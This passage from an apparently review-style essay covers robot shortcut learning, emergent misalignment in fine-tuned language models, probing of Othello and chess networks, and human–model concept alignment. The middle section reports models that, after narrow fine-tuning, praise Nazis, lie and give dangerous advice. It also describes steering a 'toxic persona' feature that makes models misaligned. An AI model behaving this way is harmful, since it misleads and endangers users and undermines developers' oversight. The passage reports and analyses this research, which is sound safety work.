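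The method was less reliable for π₀.₅. It failed in one of three training runs, and average success on the original combinations dropped from 66% to 45%. The method also requires task labels, and Gerigk and colleagues tested it on only two tasks at a time.

After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so the method had not removed that information. Gerigk and colleagues think the method works because the visual features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a more stable signal. Simply penalising attention to the image made language dominate by their measure, but π₀ still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials.

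In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead specify which differences the robot should ignore. They alter clips of robot motion by changing the viewpoint, lighting, background or image quality. One network learns to give all versions of a clip similar codes, and another learns to encode the alterations. The policy then learns to predict the first network's code for the next few moments. It acts on that prediction and on a representation of the present that training separates from the alterations.

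In a LIBERO test with swapped viewpoints, this method reduced the degree of shortcut learning from 0.73 to 0.05 and raised success from 0% to 58%. A version that used the same architecture and altered clips but mixed the task with the scene's appearance in its codes never succeeded. In a separate test with changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise, the full method averaged 69.1%, compared with 38.2% for plain imitation with the altered clips. The extra variety in the data therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement.

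On a real robot, success when the pairings of target colour and viewpoint were swapped rose from 29.7% to 80.2%, and the shortcut disappeared. A version that used a code for the present instead of the future did about as well, at 83.3%, so ignoring irrelevant differences seems to have mattered more in this test than predicting the future.

This approach depends on people knowing in advance what is irrelevant. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) presents a method that requires a similar choice, because it hides parts of the image that don't matter for the task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover shortcuts based on the layout of objects or the wording of instructions, and that a background can be irrelevant in one task but important in another. In the RoboTwin test, for example, background colour was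 a shortcut, but colour also distinguished the two mats. A robot trained to ignore all colour would stop following the background, but it couldn't obey an instruction to use the blue mat.

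## Language models that learn a character from narrow examples

Developers train chatbots in much the same way as those robots. They take a network that has already learned from a vast amount of text and fine-tune it on demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt x and the answer y it should get. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss

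L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

The loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer, and each term depends on the probability the model assigns to the next demonstrated token. This is imitation learning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Any change to the model that makes the demonstrated answers more probable lowers the loss, regardless of how it affects the model's answers on other topics.

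### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

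*Nature* published the work in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's press summary (*人工知能*), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. For both sets of questions, another language model graded the answers for alignment and coherence, so that incoherent answers did not count as misaligned.

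Two control datasets used the same coding tasks. One had secure answers. The other had answers with the same flaws, but the users requested them for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the second dataset still write insecure code about as often as the misaligned models, so they had learned the narrow task. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it gave a reason for the flawed code other than the author's malice.

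The arithmetic that narrowed "fep" to dalmatians shows how this could work. Suppose an honest assistant would slip an unrequested flaw into 5% of its answers and a malicious one into 80%. Each flawed answer then favours malice by 16 to 1, and three favour it by 4,096 to 1. If the user asks for the flaw and both assistants would comply, the answer favours neither. But an assistant that is honest except for a habit of writing insecure code would also produce the flaws 80% of the time. More flawed answers can't distinguish this assistant from the malicious one, so the learner's choice depends on which explanation had the higher prior probability.

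Later experiments make the contrast with the control less clear. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the requests for legitimate purposes and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The same wording had no such effect on models trained on secure code, and GPT-4o trained on the legitimate requests reached only 0.3%.

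The effect of training on insecure code also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, each trained twice, only two showed it in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. The effect usually appeared after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the coding task.

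### Comparing a model before and after training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice in any of eight other domains had the same effect as training on insecure code. For example, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

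They then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. An activation is the vector of numbers, h, that a network computes at one layer while processing a token. Single numbers in it rarely mean anything to a person, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild h from a few entries in a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ f_i(h) d_i.

Here b is a constant vector, each d_i is a fixed direction, and f_i(h) measures how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes most of the f_i to zero for any given token. Researchers call these entries features too, but nobody chooses them in advance. People interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

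The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and learned them from text of the kind GPT-4o saw in its original training. Wang and colleagues gave 44 prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, measured how much each feature's average activation had changed, and kept the 1,000 most promising candidates. To find out which ones affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations:

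h′ = h + α d_i.

The ten features that stood out made the original model misaligned when α was positive and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when it was negative. The most effective one, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules by having it play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm.

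Activity in the toxic persona feature increased enough in every misaligned model examined to distinguish those models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the behavioural test detected any problem. The feature could therefore help screen training data, much as researchers have found faulty translation data by reading activations.

Wang and colleagues propose that the original training teaches a model many characters, including villains. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies the characters who would give them, because this lowers the loss, and that the model also takes on those characters' other behaviour. Steering supports the second half of this account by showing that the feature can cause the broad behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether fine-tuning needs the feature to produce that behaviour.

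The change was also easy to undo. After 35 training steps on four examples of secure code each, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5%. But at the end of retraining, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining on an unrelated subject had suppressed the character more thoroughly than the coding habit.

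### Looking for the character's origins

If fine-tuning amplifies an existing character, traces of that character should be present in the model before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for them in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations came from the descriptions. These differences pointed in similar directions in four unrelated domains, including code.

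Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones made no difference. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the drop to zero does not show that a model can learn the task without the character.

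*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the autoencoder analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice made all four misaligned, at rates of 17% to 35%. Steering a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, with at most 10% of answers incoherent. In the three smaller models, steering random features from the same candidate pool had almost no effect.

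They also searched a million web documents to find the ones that most strongly activated 23 such features. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or abuse, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Others had no common subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone. The companies have not published the models' training data, so the search used a similar public collection. The results show what kind of text activates the features, but cannot prove that such text created them.

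Vetter and colleagues tested whether training on more villainous text would make a model misaligned, as might be expected if such text formed these features. They took documents that activated three of the features, cleaned them up and gave each a matching prompt. Training on these human-written texts produced misalignment rates of at most 4.6%, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had a language model write new questions and answers on the same themes. Training on these raised the misalignment rate to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Similar pairs based on random documents produced a rate of only 4% in the same model, so both the themes and the format contributed.

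Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant. A story about a villain gives the model another example of how villains behave, but a harmful answer to a user's question is an example of how the assistant behaves. The experiment can't confirm this, because the machine-written answers differed from the web documents in structure and phrasing.

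Models that become misaligned after narrow training may not have learned a coherent villainous character. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name the company or model family they came from. In nearly every case, their ability to tell their own summaries from another model's also fell to about chance. Training with random labels for who wrote which summary made the misalignment worse.

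Tagade and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning destabilises the model's usual character instead of replacing it with another. These findings could also fit Wang and colleagues' account, since amplifying a toxic character and several sarcastic ones at once might leave a model without a stable identity. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code usually still identified itself correctly, so an unstable identity does not always show in a misaligned model's ordinary answers.

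### The training method changes the lesson

The same model can learn different lessons from the same examples, depending on how developers train it. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it contains about 26 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain about 328,000, and LoRA can change W in at most 32 independent directions.

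Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Over four runs, 3.4% of the LoRA model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. The two methods had used different learning rates, but the gap remained when both used the same one.

They explain the difference as a shortcut. LoRA has little room to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it uses an existing character that writes bad code among other things. In single runs at one learning rate, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model wrote insecure code somewhat more often. A robot policy that follows the camera angle also uses the most readily available feature that fits the demonstrations, although for the language model that feature is a way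 of behaving.

Capacity is only part of the explanation, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to how closely the training data resemble the test questions in the model's representation. Steering this model away from the misaligned character during training on medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%, whereas blocking related directions in Nadaf's experiment had prevented it altogether. The two experiments used different models, training methods and ways of blocking, but the rise in misalignment suggests that fine-tuning can produce harmful behaviour in another way when the usual way is blocked.

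Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of why a narrow lesson spreads. On the "inference" account, the examples are evidence about what kind of author wrote them, and training updates a representation of the author that the model uses on every subject. On the "accumulation" account, training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. The comparison with the computer security class favours inference, because the code was the same and only its apparent purpose differed.

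To test this at the start of training, Nadaf calculated how the first update would change the probability of misaligned answers. Insecure code raised it more than the same code with an educational purpose in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. But the difference was about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and harmless chat had a larger effect than insecure code. After full training runs, models trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers at least as often as the others (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%). In this model, the apparent purpose of the code influenced the update, but other effects of training largely outweighed this influence.

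### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Developers may be able to predict how badly a fine-tuned model will behave even if they can't determine the mechanism behind it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes such predictions using only the original model's activations. The researchers used these to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt, and had a judge score how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each model, so predictions for a single prompt would probably be less accurate.

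Format affected the result even when the content stayed the same. The researchers rewrote medical advice as Python functions, for instance, and turned insecure code into conversations about programming. On average, misalignment was 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format. In one model, removing the misaligned direction found after training on insecure code raised the misalignment rate of a version trained on medical advice from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical version's own direction instead lowered the rate to 1.3%.

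Li and colleagues take these results as evidence against a general evil persona. They add that models instructed to act evil did not show the same relationship with distance, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 to +0.69. The findings are evidence against a single character that appears equally in every conversation, but they don't rule out characters that some conversations bring out more than others, which is how people would expect a role to work.

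A second method predicts behaviour in one domain from behaviour in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers and found a common relationship,

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

Here p_trained is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and p_other is its rate elsewhere. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% about 1.28. The intercept α and slope β depend on the two domains. One line fitted all five models well for transfer from medical to do-it-yourself advice (R² = 0.97).

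Changing the learning rate or training time mostly moved models along the line, so the unsafe behaviour spread less only when models learned it less well. Training only the last three layers made the line shallower. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. If both lines had an intercept of −1, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 30% of the time with the last three layers trained and 42% with the first three.

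This method needs earlier measurements for the same pair of domains. Its predictions for models left out of the fit were also better for flattery (median R² of 0.94) than for unsafe advice (0.67). Flattery spread just as easily whichever layers the researchers trained.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the instructions that come before a conversation, such as one telling the model to be playful. They trained 120 models to show habits such as flattering users or mentioning goblins, using a different instruction each time. Habits spread further beyond their instruction when it left the model's activations close to those of its default character. The further the activations were from the default, the more narrowly a habit stayed with its instruction, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. When the researchers first trained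 a model to respond to a "playful" instruction as it would by default, flattery learned under that instruction spread much more widely. This is causal evidence that habits spread further when learning them changes the default character.

### Missing concept or different default?

Wang and colleagues observe that people would describe the training task as producing insecure code, but its effect as making the model generally evil. This looks like an ontology mismatch. An apprentice who copied a malicious programmer's code might conclude that the programmer was malicious without becoming malicious too. Supervised fine-tuning does not separate the programmer from the learner in this way, because the model can lower the loss only by becoming more likely to give the programmer's answers itself.

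This is arguably not an ontology mismatch, because people and models both have the relevant concepts. People know about villains, and wrote the stories from which the models probably learned about them. The models also have the narrower concept of writing insecure code. Qwen2.5-32B learned to write it under full fine-tuning with almost no broad misalignment, and GPT-4o trained on the educational control usually learned the coding habit without the malicious character. The examples fit both "writes insecure code" and "is malicious", and the model adopts the second, so the difference would be in which concept people and models adopt by default.

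A learner with the wrong default is easier to correct than one that lacks the concept, as with the robot that guessed "laptop" instead of "electronics". The misaligned GPT-4o recovered after 35 small training steps, even when the new examples were about health, which is consistent with a default that was easy to change.

Other corrections, however, did not teach the model the narrow lesson. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to put its answers in a Python template, the rate was 25%. The model had learned to be malicious in situations that resembled its coding examples, which is a broader lesson than "write insecure code" but narrower than "be malicious everywhere".

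In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. A person could learn from the same recipes that fish dishes are poisoned, but would have little reason to expect malice towards anglers. The model had the concept of a fish recipe, but its harmful behaviour extended beyond recipes to conversations about fishing.

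Which character the model adopts therefore looks mostly like a difference in defaults, while the range of situations in which the character appears is better evidence of a mismatch. People group questions mainly by subject, but the model also groups them partly by format, as Li and colleagues found when they rewrote advice as code. So a developer who tests the model only with ordinary questions may find nothing wrong, and can't easily guess which harmless-looking request will resemble the training examples closely enough to bring the character back.

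## What Othello and chess networks represent

Behaviour gives only indirect evidence of how a network groups situations. To look at its concepts more directly, researchers train a probe, a small model that takes the network's activations as input and predicts some property of the situation. A linear probe can only weight and add up the numbers in an activation vector x. To choose between three classes, it calculates

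p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where the matrix W gives each class a score and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe replaces W with a small neural network, so it can also combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but a powerful probe may be computing the concept from simpler features in the activations. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights. The network may also contain the information without using it, so researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

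### A board the network never saw

Board games are convenient for such tests because the exact state of the board is known. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training games consisted of random legal moves, each written as a single token such as C5. The training data did not specify that there was a board, that C5 is next to C6, or that discs have colours.

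On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, which shows that the model had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

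| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the random network, so the probe's power alone can't explain its success on the trained one. To test whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently, such as black instead of white. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play (0.06 errors against 2.59).

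### Black and white, or mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for "black" and "white". This offered a simpler explanation for the earlier linear probes' poor results, which had suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

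The first move of a game shows how the two descriptions relate. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. It is then White's turn.

| Square | Colour before | With Black to move | Colour after | With White to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Empty | Empty | Black | Yours |
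| D4 | Black | Mine | Black | Yours |
| D5 | White | Yours | Black | Yours |
| E4 | White | Yours | White | Mine |
| E5 | Black | Mine | Black | Yours |

In terms of colour, only C5 and D5 have changed. In relative terms, only D5 keeps its label, because it changed colour just as the turn passed to the other player. The three untouched discs have all switched labels.

White can now play C4, C6 or E6. Each move traps a "yours" disc between the new disc and the "mine" disc on E4. Black's first move worked the same way, so with relative labels the network needs only one rule for both players. Nanda and colleagues call this, in hindsight, a sensible way to represent a symmetrical game.

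To translate between the descriptions, let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Let c be +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square, and let m be +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty. Then

m = t · c and c = t · m.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other. On Black's turns, "mine" means "black", so a linear probe trained only on those positions would do equally well with either pair of labels. Over a whole game, however, t changes, and the probe would have to multiply t by m, but it can only add.

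The 75% score is consistent with this. In the data of Li and colleagues, about 53% of squares were empty, and empty squares are easy to recognise because they do not appear in the list of moves. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 53% + 47%/2, or about 76%. The linear probes for "black" and "white" had apparently learned almost nothing about colour, even though the network represented the board almost perfectly.

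The alignment measure of Bobu and colleagues is also linear, so it would give Othello-GPT a poor score when compared with a person who thinks of the pieces as black or white. A poor score can therefore mean that the network lacks a concept, or only that the network and the person use different variables.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses the relative description by steering it along the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction. Changing a disc's owner this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. This worked about as well as the earlier method, which needed repeated adjustments through a nonlinear probe.

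The network's internal board doesn't explain all of its behavior, however. In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves by then, so a simpler rule could be enough. Altering the internal board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network seems to use both methods.

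In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions." They imagine a network that predicts gravity and has a neuron representing the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law uses the square, so this may be the more natural variable, even though a researcher looking for distance would call the representation nonlinear.

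### When the machine is the demonstrator

The strongest chess player is a machine, so people have reason to learn from its demonstrations. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond to something in its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people don't have.

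Training a probe requires examples already labelled with the concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers collected positions in which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, preferred different moves. Any difference between the two versions came from what AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

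For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with inferior ones from its search. Let z⁺_t be the network's activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻_t its activations at the same point in an inferior line. The concept is a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t.

The inequalities require whatever v measures to be at least as strong throughout the good plan as in the bad one. The researchers reversed the sign for plans that work by preventing something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most of the entries at zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so in practice the good plan has to score higher by some margin.

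Any other position whose best plan satisfies the inequalities for the same v is a prototype, an example of the concept in use. Most vectors found this way represent concepts that are familiar or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered the vectors twice.

The first filter tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. It trained on some of the prototypes and was tested on others. When a concept was useful, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

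The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then measured how well k directions from each set could rebuild v:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ β_i h_i‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γ_i a_i‖².

The h_i come from the human games and the a_i from AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better, and a concept's score had to be positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

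The novelty score measures what people play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand a slow, risky plan but avoid it because a simpler one is good enough against an opponent who is short of time, whereas AlphaZero trained to find the best move regardless of the opponent.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each received four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied them with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

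| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

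Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero rather than about seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

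The study also had no control group. Some grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student network did. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the players improved because they learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they expect it to matter less for champions, who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

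Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may not have lacked a concept. Strong players all know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. The combination surprised the grandmasters, one of whom called it "not natural". The researchers suggest that people have prior assumptions about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces. If so, the grandmasters and AlphaZero differ in their defaults, as did the children and adults Xu and Tenenbaum studied.

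Schut and colleagues admit, however, that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of this concept share. If it were only a familiar idea with a higher priority, a chess expert should be able to name it. The evidence best fits the view that people have the parts of the concept but lack the category, so they don't group these positions as calling for the same kind of plan.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) analysed a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien, which may be right, but a low score alone doesn't show that the human concepts are gone. The score for "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT was 75%, even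 though the network had a nearly perfect record of the board.

### Where language models draw the lines

A language model's word categories can't be checked against a true board, so researchers compare them with people's judgements. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used three psychology studies from the 1970s that cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. For each of more than 40 models, they used an algorithm to sort the model's internal vectors for these items into as many clusters as there were human categories. Agreement between the clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.55 in the models' best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

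The models matched people much less well within categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, for example, but for most models the correlation between these typicality ratings and the model's similarity scores was below 0.2. The test used the models' vectors for words out of context and a simple measure of similarity, so it may have missed information stored in another form. It also left out leading commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose internal vectors are not public.

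A probe can find a human category in a network even if the category isn't one of the network's own main divisions. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, separated the two by training a probe on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, and letting it reach the answer through 32 hidden classes:

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ_i exp(W_i x)).

The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a phrase belongs to whichever class i has the highest score W_i x. The training data don't specify the classes, so any recognisable categories must come from the network's representation. In BERT-large, an ordinary probe trained on standard labels such as "person" and "date" matched those labels with a score of 0.87 out of 1, while the classes that emerged without labels scored only 0.48. BERT clearly separated dates and organisations, but it grouped people with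 countries and nationalities. ELMo, another early model, separated people from everything else.

Current models show a similar gap between what they can distinguish and what they use. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four types: sensory and physical experience, emotions and inner states, social content, and verbal associations. For each type, they correlated its frequency across the nouns in models' answers with its frequency in people's answers. The best model's average correlation was 0.38, while two groups of people would reach an estimated 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people. Larger models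 were not reliably closer to people. A second experiment, with 235 other words and a different set of types, gave almost the same result (0.37 against 0.92).

When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour and taste, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models did better. They also used sparse autoencoders to find features for some of these dimensions in two of Google's Gemma models, and steering along those features made the models produce more properties of the matching type. So the models represent many of the dimensions people use to describe abstract words, but don't use them as people do unless asked.

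Several other studies from 2026 fit this account. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, 20 people and five models rated 766 words on ten dimensions, and larger models came closer to people's ratings, though not equally on every dimension. According to *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, some models represent category membership only weakly and often use word associations instead. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* reports that people move further in meaning from one item to the next than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o do.

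*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* identifies 65 concepts that current models may be unable to articulate, many of them connected with identity and social groups. Earlier studies had measured human agreement on 37 of these, and people agreed at least moderately on 76% of those 37. Conversely, people agreed poorly on 53% of 679 concepts that models conveyed more successfully, including how funny a text is. Poor agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people lack the concept, since they may share an idea of funniness but find different jokes funny.

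Finding a variable that translates exactly between two representations confirms that they differ only by a change of variables. In Othello, that variable was whose turn it was, so neither people nor the network lacked a concept. Asking a model to rate abstract words gives a similar but less complete translation, which suggests that much of the difference there lies in defaults. Nobody has found a comparable translation for AlphaZero's plans, so they are the best candidates among these cases for concepts that people lacked.

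## Correcting a robot's features through language

When a household robot does something wrong, its owner can tell it what it has missed, which is faster than comparing concepts through probes and puzzles. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, from October 2026, presents FLEX, a system that uses a linear reward θ · Φ(τ) and gets the features Φ from the person's words and the weights θ from demonstrations.

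The argument for this division is that a detour round a laptop shows the robot what to do but not why, while "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" identifies both the object and the danger. Demonstrations are better at conveying priorities, because few people could say how many centimetres the robot should detour to protect a laptop, but they can show it.

### From guided motions to words

Earlier robots learned new features from motions that people demonstrated specifically to teach them. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, for example, a person guides the robot's arm away from a laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) tested a first version of this method in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* with 12 people, who taught three features in a simulator, using ten guided motions for each feature. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than those of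 a network trained on an expert's demonstrations. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, and they acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

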